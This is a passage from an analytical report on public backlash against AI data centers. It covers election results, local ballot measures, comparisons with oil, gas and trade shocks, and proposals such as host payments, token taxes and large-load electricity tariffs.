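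Samsung's workers want chip sales to keep growing and want a larger share of the profits, so theirs is a dispute about who gets the gains of the AI boom, not a backlash against AI. Hollywood's screenwriters came closer to a backlash in 2023, when they struck for 148 days. Pay was a major issue, but they also won limits on AI, including a rule that studios cannot require them to use it.

Boycotts are even harder to sustain. A person who cancels a chatbot subscription loses a useful service but hardly affects the company, so boycotts also face the free-rider problem. Many people use AI through an employer or inside other software and cannot easily refuse it. The Annenberg survey also showed that many opponents of data centers often use AI themselves.

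### Local recalls and the elections of 2025

Votes are most clearly about data centers when little else is at stake. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the port canceled the project the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data center. Data Center Watch lists both cases in its first report.

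The state elections of November 2025 are harder to interpret. *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights* (Goldman, 2025) describes the candidates' positions shortly before the vote. In Virginia, the Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, wanted technology companies to pay a "fair share" of the cost of the grid. The Republican, Winsome Earle-Sears, supported more data centers and blamed clean energy rules for higher costs. In New Jersey, the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, wanted data centers to help pay for modernizing the grid, while the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, wanted to attract more of them and build gas plants.

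Spanberger won Virginia by about 15 percentage points, and Sherrill won New Jersey by about 14. A year earlier, the Democratic presidential candidate, Kamala Harris, had carried each state by about 6 points. Both states moved toward the Democrats by similar amounts, even though Virginia has by far the larger data center industry. New Jersey voters had a different grievance, a rise of about 20 percent in electricity prices that June after PJM's capacity auction. A general turn against President Trump's party is a simpler explanation for both swings, though they could also reflect data centers in Virginia and electricity prices in New Jersey.

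Georgia provides better evidence that electricity prices can move votes. It is one of about ten states where voters elect utility regulators. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, challenged Republican members of the Public Service Commission. Hubbard campaigned on data centers, claiming they paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid 21. Both won by more than 20 points in a state that Trump had carried by 2 points the year before.

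The size of that swing is partly misleading. Far fewer people voted than in 2024, and city elections in Atlanta probably brought out more Democrats than Republicans. But voters were choosing people whose main job is to set utility prices, so the price of electricity was hard to ignore. Data centers were only part of the complaint. Georgia Power had raised its prices six times in less than three years, partly to pay for two nuclear reactors that cost far more than planned.

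### The ballot measures of November 2026

Some voters in the congressional elections of November 3, 2026 also voted directly on data centers. In late September, Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures that had advanced during the 2026 election cycle. By October 21, the November ballot had 41, according to Merino (2026) in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) reports that all were local and that voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of them.

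| Result | Type of measure | Number | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full or partial bans | 17 | California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Approved | Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Approved | Nonbinding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected | Rezoning and other steps toward building | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |
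| Rejected | Nonbinding statements of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected | A review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain large developments, including data centers. (Miklian's list of 42 measures contains no exception.) Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year.

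These results are stronger evidence than a poll because most of the measures had legal force, and only nine were purely advisory. The results also separate the issue from party loyalty, since someone could vote for a ban on data centers and for every Republican on the same ballot.

But the 41 measures are not a representative sample of the country. Twenty-one were in Ohio, and four of those concerned land in one city, Wilmington. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people already care enough to collect signatures or where officials expect a dispute. Opponents won almost everywhere they got a vote, but that does not show they would win in any given American county.

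### What 78 percent and 94 percent mean

Data Center Watch also tracked 950 candidates in 470 congressional races and 74 candidates for governor in 36 states, and sorted them by their documented positions on data centers. Its *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) covers the 393 members of Congress and 34 governors whose victories were clear by November 4.

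| Documented position | Elected to Congress | Elected governor |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 61 (16%) | 12 (35%) |
| Regulation or conditional development | 246 (63%) | 20 (59%) |
| Regulation, based only on one House vote | 68 (17%) | – |
| Active support without restrictions | 3 (1%) | 0 |
| No clear position | 15 (4%) | 2 (6%) |

The first two rows add up to 78 percent of the winners in Congress and 94 percent of the governors. Hardly any winners openly supported data centers without conditions, so politicians of both parties evidently see little benefit in taking that position. The parties differ on how far to go. Half of the elected Democratic governors supported a ban or moratorium, compared with one of the 12 Republicans, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire.

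Most of these winners are not part of a backlash in the strict sense, because they want to change the terms on which companies build data centers. The category "regulation or conditional development" can include both a politician who would welcome any data center whose developer pays for its power lines and one who would impose conditions that few companies could meet. Only the 16 percent in Congress and 35 percent of governors who favor bans or moratoriums clearly want to stop construction, though a moratorium may be brief.

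The coding also doesn't measure how much a politician cares. Someone who mentioned data centers once in an interview may count the same as someone who campaigned mainly on them. Seventy-seven congressional races were still undecided when the sample was taken, and since those tend to be close, the sample probably contains too many safe seats. It also excludes the senators who were not up for election.

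Above all, a list of winners' positions cannot show that the positions helped them win, because it leaves out what the losers said. If 78 percent of losing candidates also favored regulation, the issue could hardly have decided who won. In a 2025 race for the board of Prince William County, Virginia, for example, the Republican and the Democrat both called for a ban on new data centers. Opponents of data centers were certain to get a supervisor who agreed with them, but voters could not use the issue to choose between the two.

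### Did data centers move the 2026 vote?

In the midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking him over data centers. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline".

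Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that lawmakers who favored AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. But we can't tell whether boosters were more likely to lose without knowing their share among all House Republicans. If 85 percent were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote.

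The ratings also depend on what they measure. Newsweek classed Husted as a booster, although Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to keep households from paying for data centers' grid upgrades. A researcher who looked only at that bill might have classed Husted as a supporter of regulation.

There are three main explanations for the Democrats' success, and they predict different patterns:

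- If voters were reacting to data centers themselves, Republicans should have done worst near planned projects, and Republicans who opposed those projects should have lost fewer votes.
- If voters were reacting to electricity prices, Republicans should have done worst where bills had risen most, whether or not there were data centers nearby.
- If voters were turning against the president's party, Republicans should have lost ground almost everywhere.

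The results fit the last prediction best. By the afternoon of November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and increased their numbers in 54 chambers across 33 states, according to Bonatesta. Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. Democrats gained more seats, 308, in 2018, midway through Trump's first term, when data centers were not a national issue. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War.

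Data centers could still have added to a general swing. Ayotte, who had proposed a pause on new data centers, won in New Hampshire while Republicans lost both chambers of the state's legislature. Her win would fit with opposition to data centers protecting a Republican, but she was already governor and may have been popular for other reasons. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had ordered a pause in the summer on connecting data centers to the grid, and Republicans still lost the governorship. Two states with different results are not enough to show whether opposing data centers helped Republicans.

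Campaigns spent heavily on ads about data centers, which shows that they expected the subject to win votes. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) puts the value of TV ads featuring data centers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But the ads often combined data centers with other complaints. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data centers were an example of both because builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher electric bills.

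That combination makes the causes hard to separate even in principle. A voter angry about a high electric bill may blame a data center because an ad suggested it, and may also dislike the president because of the bill. Data Center Watch wrote that opposition to data centers influenced the 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, but by September 2026 it saw only "limited evidence" that positions on data centers consistently determine who wins. The November results don't give much reason to revise that judgment for national and state elections, although the ballot measures leave little doubt about how people vote when data centers are the only question.

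### How trade with China changed votes

The best evidence that economic losses can move votes comes from an earlier shock. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how growing imports from China affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into local labor markets and measured how exposed each one was. For each industry, they calculated

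area's share of the industry's national jobs × growth in imports from China ÷ number of workers in the area

and then added up the industries. Suppose that an area has 1 percent of the country's furniture jobs and 50,000 workers, and that furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion. Its exposure from furniture is

1 percent × $5 billion ÷ 50,000 = $1,000 per worker

Imports can also grow because American demand is rising, which would itself affect local jobs. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted exposure from the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries, a shift-share instrument like those in the studies of data centers and local jobs. They found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points, or about 480 jobs in an area with 80,000 working-age people.

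Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi then applied the same approach to elections in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). Between 2000 and 2016, places more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward Republicans in presidential elections and became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of area. In a note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

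These studies compare places with different losses, as research on the 2026 elections would need to do. They also show that an economic loss can change how people vote even when neither party offers to reverse it. Exposed areas were already moving toward Republicans before 2016, when most Republican leaders still supported free trade. So electricity prices could have affected how people voted even if few voters mention them when pollsters ask about data centers.

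But the losses from trade with China were concentrated in particular towns and among workers who lost most of their income. In the example above, 480 people might each lose a job that paid $40,000 a year. A household that pays an extra $60 a year for electricity loses less than a six-hundredth as much as one of those workers. Autor and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a closed factory can change how a town votes, but they don't show whether a slightly higher electric bill can do the same across a whole region.

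If AI eliminates many jobs in particular occupations or places, the comparison with factory workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports will become much closer. Displaced workers will have no local board that can stop a distant company from using AI to answer its phones, just as factory workers had none that could keep out Chinese furniture. And because the company will no longer need their labor, they will have little leverage except their votes.

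## Would sharing the gains reduce the backlash?

If people oppose data centers because others get the gains, giving them a share should reduce their opposition. Oil and gas provide several test cases. Norway puts its oil income into a public fund, Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend, and gas companies in Pennsylvania pay whoever owns the gas underground.

The test is imperfect because someone who accepts a data center in return for $1,000 a year may want the money and never have cared about fairness. A payment that doesn't reduce opposition may have been too small or gone to the wrong people. The most useful comparisons are between people who live with the same disruption but receive different amounts, or who receive the same amount and still disagree.

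### Norway's oil fund

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent. The state also owns shares in many oil fields and two-thirds of the largest producer, Equinor. The state's net cash flow from oil and gas in 2025 was about 664 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). That is roughly $12,000 per resident.

The money goes into a fund that the central bank invests abroad, partly to avoid Dutch disease. Parliament decides how much to withdraw each year. Under a rule that the parties have broadly accepted since 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3 percent. A fund worth 20 trillion kroner would provide about 600 billion a year. In 2025, withdrawals paid for about a quarter of the national budget. Residents receive their share through schools, hospitals and pensions instead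 of a check from the fund.

Most Norwegians support the oil and gas industry. In a November 2025 survey, a record 62 percent wanted to keep drilling at the same rate, according to AFP's *Record support in Norway for fossil fuel drilling* (2025). Offshore Norge's *Holdninger til norsk olje- og gass* (2026), a survey of 3,026 people for the industry's trade association, found that 68 percent wanted to keep exploring for oil and gas. When asked to choose between keeping the industry and having worse welfare services, 74 percent chose the industry, but that question assumes that welfare services would get worse without it. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, reported in *New Report Reveals Majority of Voters Want Norway to Cut Back* that 57 percent wanted to stop exploring or slow down. Some people would probably give both answers, since a person can want exploration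 to continue more slowly.

Offshore Norge's regional results fit the idea that sharing builds support. In the south and west, where most of the industry is, 70 percent wanted to keep exploring. So did 72 percent in eastern Norway outside the Oslo area, although far fewer people there work in oil.

Other results in the same survey show the limits of sharing. Support for exploration rose by 9 percentage points in a year when the fund worked as before, so something else must have changed people's minds. Support also ranged from 13 percent among Green Party voters to 96 percent among voters for the right-wing Progress Party, though all benefit from the same fund. A share of the money evidently does not satisfy people who object to oil because of the climate.

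### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska's dividend began as a response to concentrated gains. After oil prices jumped in 1979, the state spent far more, and residents could see that much of the money went to particular groups, such as government workers and the construction industry. Goldsmith (2010) recounts in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* that Governor Jay Hammond proposed paying everyone in cash. His first plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the courts found this unconstitutional. Since 1982, the state has paid all eligible residents, including children, equal amounts.

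The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976. It receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties, the payments that companies make to the owner of the oil. The state constitution protects the principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings. The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to APFC, the state corporation that manages it. The state may draw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and this draw supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue, according to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

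Goldsmith wrote in 2010 that no legislator would propose a smaller dividend, for fear of losing every later election. At the time, a formula divided half of the fund's average earnings among the recipients. Lawmakers have since abandoned the formula as unaffordable and now decide the amount each year, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, the state House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the final amount was $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief for nearly 600,000 people. The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, or 15 percent of the $4.0 billion draw from the fund. Most of the rest pays for public services.

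Alaskans strongly favor oil development, but the dividend may have little to do with it. Goldsmith attributes a third of the state's jobs to oil, directly or indirectly, and oil money let the state abolish its income tax. The dividend itself depends on the stock market much more than on new drilling. Suppose that a new field pays $400 million in royalties. A quarter of that goes into the fund, and the state can draw 5 percent of it a year:

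$400 million × 25% × 5% = $5 million a year

$5 million ÷ 600,000 people ≈ $8 each

Even if the legislature spent the whole amount on dividends, each resident would gain only $8 a year from the new field. As Goldsmith points out, the dividend gave Alaskans a reason to defend the fund against politicians who might spend it, but that is different from a reason to want more oil wells.

### Shale gas in Pennsylvania and New York

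Shale gas allows a closer comparison, because neighbors can receive very different amounts. In most countries the state owns the gas underground, but in the United States the landowner often does. Companies that want to drill pay for a lease and then a royalty, which Pennsylvania law sets at one-eighth of the gas's value or more. If a well produces $5 million of gas and a family owns a tenth of the land it draws from, the family gets at least

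$5 million × 10% × 12.5% = $62,500

A family across the road may get nothing, because it rents or because a previous owner kept the gas rights. Both families live with the trucks, the noise and the risk to their water.

Drilling raised local incomes on average. In *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* (2017), James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote found that each $1 million of new oil and gas production brought the producing county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. After also accounting for harms such as noise, traffic and crime, Alexander Bartik and colleagues estimated in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (2019) that fracking was worth about $2,500 a year to the average household, though this ranged from more than $10,000 in some shale regions to about zero in others.

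House prices show how unevenly the costs fell. Lucija Muehlenbachs, Elisheba Spiller and Christopher Timmins studied Pennsylvania home sales in *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (2015) and found that homes close to gas wells lost roughly 10 to 17 percent of their value if they relied on their own groundwater. Nearby homes with piped water gained slightly in value, probably because buyers expected lease payments.

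People who receive money from drilling tend to support it more. Jill Kriesky and colleagues (2013) compared two neighboring counties in western Pennsylvania and found more support in the one with more drilling, where more families had signed leases. But people who already liked drilling were also more likely to sign. Viktar Fedaseyeu, Erik Gilje and Philip Strahan avoided that problem in *Voter Preferences and Political Change* (2015) by comparing places with and without shale. Republican candidates, who were friendlier to the industry, gained votes where shale boomed. Those booms brought jobs as well as royalties, so the study does not isolate the effect of sharing the gains.

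The Marcellus Shale rock formation lies under both Pennsylvania and New York. Pennsylvania let companies drill thousands of wells, while New York held back permits from 2008 and announced a ban in December 2014. New York's landowners also stood to gain from drilling, and many in the counties along the Pennsylvania border had signed leases and campaigned for it. But New York's governor answered to many more voters in and around New York City, who would get no royalties and whose drinking water comes partly from land above the shale. The state's health commissioner concluded that there was too little evidence that fracking was safe. Many towns had also banned it, and the state's highest court had upheld their right to do so.

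Pennsylvania had a long history of coal, oil and gas production, and drilling was well under way before opposition grew. In 2012 the state also began charging companies a fee for each well and giving much of the money to the counties and towns where they drilled. The payments probably helped limit opposition, but they began after the main decision to allow drilling.

Royalties created supporters in both states, but in New York opponents outnumbered them. Data centers create even fewer such supporters because only a few landowners sell land for them.

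### Payments to communities that host data centers

A data center's owner can pay a town through property taxes, a negotiated fund for schools and roads, or discounts on residents' electricity bills. The British government has planned similar discounts for homes near new power lines, worth up to £250 a year for ten years. A data center can also offer benefits other than money, such as waste heat. Social Europe describes a planned €5.6 billion data center near Rostock, Germany, that would create only about 120 permanent jobs but could heat local homes.

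How much good a payment does depends on how many people share it. Suppose that an owner pays $10 million a year:

| Who shares the money | Households | Amount for each per year |
|---|---|---|
| Homes closest to the site | 200 | $50,000 |
| The whole town | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Customers across the regional grid | 25 million | $0.40 |

The payment could more than make up for noise and traffic near the site. It would do almost nothing for 25 million households that each pay an extra $60 a year for electricity. Compensating them would take $1.5 billion a year. Changing how utilities charge data centers would be a more direct remedy.

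Companies could afford to offer host towns a lot. The median amount that people in the University of Virginia survey wanted was $10,000. Paying that to each of 10,000 households would cost $100 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. But some respondents wanted far more or refused any amount.

Towns may also be able to ask for more than before. Gradient Flow points out that companies were seeking subsidies two years ago, and that some officials now think they can refuse them and demand larger benefits because fewer places welcome data centers. It suggests that states set minimum terms so that a small town does not have to negotiate alone with some of the world's richest companies.

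Loudoun County is the best available test of whether a large local payment reduces opposition, and the result is discouraging for the industry. Data centers save the owner of an average home there perhaps $2,000 a year in property tax, yet residents still pressed officials to stop new ones. The opposition might have been stronger without the savings. Residents might also take the savings for granted, since their tax bills don't show how much data centers reduce them.

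### A tax on AI use

Building owners make the local payments, but much of the profit from AI may arise elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce, and companies often charge by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $20 would owe $2 to the government of the customer's country. Countries without AI companies or data centers would therefore also collect some revenue.

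To stop companies from underreporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count. If the provider could not do this, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use for that kind of model. Auditors would look inside the company's systems only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable outside checks do not yet exist, and that businesses could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers.

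The tax might not fall on the people who gain most from AI. If companies raised their prices by the full amount of the tax, users would pay all of it and shareholders would lose only through lower sales. Irwin and colleagues warn that this could price out people who can barely afford AI. They would exempt smaller AI companies and AI that businesses buy for use in their own production. The second exemption avoids taxing the same product several times, but it would also let a company replace its accountants with AI and owe no token tax.

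Other objections are that the tax would slow innovation and that the United States might retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments could wait until AI profits are very large, and that a group of countries acting together would be harder to threaten. If governments wait, though, the tax will do nothing about today's backlash. It also wouldn't compensate ratepayers or people who live near data centers unless governments spent the money on them.

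### South Korea's "national dividend"

South Korea is closer to sharing AI profits directly, because its chip makers already pay a lot of extra tax. In May 2026 the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "national dividend" for start-ups, artists, pensions, and basic incomes in farming and fishing communities. The Taipei Times (2026) described it as a tax on AI profits. But according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*, the idea was to share unexpectedly high revenue from existing taxes, with Norway's fund as the model. That version would not raise chip makers' taxes. Investors still reacted badly, and the president's office called the proposal Kim's personal view.

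In August the government chose something more like Norway's approach. It announced a "Future Fund" of at least 100 trillion won (about $76 billion) to invest the extra revenue in new industries, education, young people and poorer regions, according to Jun (2026), *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*.

The leader of the ruling party, Kim Min-seok, has now proposed something closer to Alaska's. Kim Bo-kyoung (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, describes a cash "K-Bonus" for the whole population, meant to help households whose incomes fell by 2.1 percent after inflation in the third quarter. Some analysts think that the government could use a fifth of the Future Fund's planned spending for 2027:

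20% × 38.97 trillion won ≈ 7.8 trillion won

7.8 trillion won ÷ 52 million people = 150,000 won each, or about $114

Fiscal researcher Rhie Sang-min replied that the government may move that fifth only between existing programs, so parliament would have to approve a supplementary budget. The main opposition party calls the plan a bid for votes and argues it would add to inflation just as the central bank is raising interest rates.

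The K-Bonus would spread concentrated gains across the whole population, since two companies account for much of the extra tax. But everyone would get the same amount, however the boom had affected them. A machinery worker with shorter hours and a Samsung engineer with a large bonus would each receive $114.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host community payment | Data center owner | Town or nearest homes | Ratepayers elsewhere on the grid |
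| Token tax | AI companies, or users through higher prices | Government where people use AI | Neighbors and ratepayers, unless the government pays them |
| Future Fund | Chip makers, through existing taxes | Public investment programs | Households that need money now |
| K-Bonus | Chip makers, through existing taxes | Every resident equally | People whose losses exceed the payment |

### Bribes, consent and stipends

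Offering people money to accept a burden can make them less willing to accept it. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss village that was a possible site for nuclear waste. About 51 percent were willing to accept the waste. When interviewers offered a yearly payment of several thousand dollars per person, the share fell to 25 percent. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many people had been willing to accept the waste out of civic duty, and that payment weakened this motive.

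Few Americans consider hosting a data center a civic duty, so payments may have less goodwill to erode. But Gradient Flow warns that a larger payment can look like an attempt to buy consent, especially after secret negotiations. People seem more comfortable taking money they regard as already theirs. Norway's energy minister describes oil as belonging to the Norwegian people, and Goldsmith notes a similar belief among Alaskans about their state's resources. The public doesn't own AI in that way, but Social Europe argues for a public share on the grounds that citizens help pay for the power grids and supercomputers that AI companies use.

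Some opponents want a say more than they want money. When a developer sues a town for rejecting its project and wins a settlement, as happened in Saline Township, money for local schools may not reduce opposition much. Gradient Flow argues that such a settlement still leaves the impression that a rich company has overruled a democratic decision. A fair agreement would therefore have to let residents see the terms, enforce them and refuse the project. Some towns would refuse, so such agreements might not lead to more data centers.

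Holmes raises a larger objection to payments that replace wages. Workers can strike, but people who live on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor control have no labor to withhold, so they might be comfortable and still have little power over whoever pays them.

Evidence from Alaska's cash dividend is somewhat reassuring. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) found that a 10 percent larger dividend, about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people. In contrast, the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi (2020) found that older Alaskans whose cash payments under an earlier program began before the 1976 election were less likely to vote, but the sample was small and included only people who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent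 Cash Transfers* found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though it increased part-time work.

However, the payment in these studies added only 3 percent to the average Alaskan's income in 2009. The studies show that a modest dividend doesn't necessarily make people passive, but Holmes is worried about people who have no other income. For them, the legislature's decision to abandon the dividend formula is the more relevant precedent. Alaskans could absorb the loss because most of them had wages, which a household living on its dividend would not have.

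## Rules that make data centers pay for the power they need

Instead of compensating households for higher electricity bills, governments can try to keep data centers from raising those bills in the first place. How well this works depends on targeting, or how closely a rule acts on a cost and on the party that causes it. Three questions help to judge it:

- Does the rule act on the harm itself?
- Does it charge the party that causes the harm?
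- Does the harm shrink if everyone complies?

Suppose restaurants pour grease down their drains and clog a town's sewer. If the town makes every restaurant install a grease trap, the answer to all three questions is yes. If it taxes restaurants and spends the money on a park, the restaurants pay but the sewer still clogs. If it raises everyone's water bill to clean the sewer more often, the sewer works but people who didn't clog it have to help pay. And if it only makes restaurants measure their grease, they can all comply while the sewer stays clogged.

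A rule can also protect customers from increases in one part of their electricity bill but not another. For example, a data center may pay for every wire that leads to it and still raise the price of power for a whole region.

### How a large-load tariff works

A utility normally pays for the lines and substations a customer needs and recovers the money through bills over several decades. This is safe for a new neighborhood, where new families replace those who move out, but riskier when a single company accounts for all the demand. Existing rates and contracts also let data centers shift some of their energy costs to other customers, according to a review of 50 regulatory proceedings cited in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026).

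A large-load tariff usually has four protections:

- **Minimum payments:** the data center pays for most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
- **A long contract:** the minimum payments continue for ten years or more.
- **An exit fee:** a company that leaves early pays some or all of what the utility has yet to recover.
- **Collateral:** the company provides cash or a bank guarantee that the utility can collect if the company goes bankrupt.

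Suppose a utility spends $240 million on equipment for a data center and plans to recover $12 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. The data center closes after five years, after paying $60 million. The utility has 500,000 other customers and finds no new user for the equipment.

| Contract terms | Data center pays after closing | Left for other customers | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
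| Ordinary terms | $0 | $180 million | $360 |
| 12-year contract with 85% minimum payments | $71.4 million | $108.6 million | $217 |
| Exit fee for the whole remaining cost | $180 million | $0 | $0 |
| Same exit fee, but the company is bankrupt and left $100 million in collateral | $100 million | $80 million | $160 |

The contract lasts 12 years, but the equipment takes 20 years to pay off. The exit fee covers the remaining cost only if the company can pay it. Collateral matters because developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may own little besides the empty building.

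There is a real risk that a data center will close early or never open. TechRadar's *The storm is here* reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has called its own long-term demand forecasts "likely overstated". In the same article, Mark McNees, who teaches entrepreneurship at Florida State University, says that some companies reserve power mainly to keep it from competitors.

### Ohio and Wisconsin

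Ohio's regulators approved one of the first such tariffs in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers larger than 25 megawatts have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years including a start-up period. They also have to show that they can afford it, and pay an exit fee if they cancel. Requests to connect to AEP Ohio's grid then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have moved elsewhere, but many were probably speculative.

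On April 24, 2026, Wisconsin's Public Service Commission ruled that data centers must pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need. The commission wrote that utilities "must not shift those costs onto other customers", according to TechRadar. Less than two weeks earlier, Maryland's legislature had passed a bill that makes data centers pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Energy Storage Wire's *Maryland RELIEF Act Bars Data Center Grid Costs from Utility Bills*.

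These rules do well on all three questions for equipment that a utility builds to serve a data center. They address the cost of that equipment and charge the company that needs it. If every data center complies, other customers stop paying for it.

Wisconsin's rule can make data centers pay for more than Ohio's can because Wisconsin's utilities own power plants. If a utility there builds a gas plant for a data center, regulators can charge the data center for it. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants, so its tariff mainly covers the cost of wires. Its customers' power comes from the PJM market, where a new data center can raise the price for everyone.

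Regulators also have to decide which costs a data center caused. Suppose a utility builds a $2 billion gas plant, a data center needs 60 percent of its output, and the rest replaces an old coal plant. The data center company will argue that it owes $1.2 billion. Consumer advocates may reply that the coal plant could have run for another 15 years, so the company should pay the whole $2 billion. McNees considers such disputes technical problems that can be solved, and expects the politics to be harder because data center companies are also employers and political donors.

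### Costs that a tariff cannot reach

The invented utility with scarce capacity, whose costs rose by $181.5 million when a data center opened, shows the limits of a tariff. A strict tariff could charge the data center for the costs of serving it:

$10 million for lines + $7.5 million for capacity + $44 million for energy = $61.5 million

The data center has paid for everything the utility bought or built for it, but the $120 million in higher market prices remains, so a household's yearly bill rises from $1,000 to $1,120.

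That is more than the $1,074 the household would pay if the data center paid the same average price as everyone else. Under the strict tariff, the data center covers its own costs but pays nothing toward the existing grid. The rules should therefore require data centers to pay for their own upgrades and a share of the utility's other fixed costs.

State regulators could try to charge the data center for the $120 million too, but their authority ends at the state border. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in Ohio, but Ohio's regulators do not set that data center's rates. If Virginia's regulators charged it extra, they would normally use the money to lower bills in Virginia. Only the federal regulator, FERC, can change the rules of the wholesale market in both states.

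Transmission lines that serve several states raise the same problem. Maryland's ratepayer advocate has complained to FERC that PJM makes customers pay for lines that data centers need but that don't benefit those customers (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). Maryland's own law can't prevent this if the data centers are in another state.

A tariff can still lower capacity prices indirectly. PJM buys capacity for many data centers that companies have not yet built. If collateral and exit fees drive away speculative projects, PJM can forecast less demand and buy less capacity. This works only if the tariff applies before PJM makes its forecast and PJM removes the canceled projects.

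### What bringing their own power would add

Some lawmakers want data centers to supply their own electricity, an idea known as "bring your own generation". Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright telling developers that if there isn't enough power for them, "you got to bring the energy with you". Unlike a large-load tariff, this approach would directly address the shortage that raises wholesale prices.

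Crampes and Estache use a simple model to show why it matters who pays for new plants. When capacity matches demand,

price of electricity = running cost + cost of capacity

If running a plant costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and building it costs 6, the price is 10 cents. Suppose existing customers use all 10 gigawatts of capacity, and then a data center arrives and takes 1 gigawatt whatever the price. The existing customers have to cut back to 9 gigawatts, and the price may have to rise to 15 cents before they do.

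Once someone builds another gigawatt, the price can return to 10 cents, provided that the data center pays for the new plant. If the utility spreads the cost over its other customers instead, they pay 10.6 cents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Crampes and Estache's conclusion that existing customers probably lose at first, and recover later only if the data center finances its own capacity and lacks the bargaining power to demand special terms. Their model leaves out transmission and assumes that new plants cost no more than old ones. Gas turbines are now scarce and expensive, so prices might not fall all the way back.

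The power also has to come from new capacity. A data center that buys the output of an existing nuclear plant has its own supply on paper, but other customers then have to replace the power they used to get from that plant, so the contract does nothing to relieve a regional shortage.

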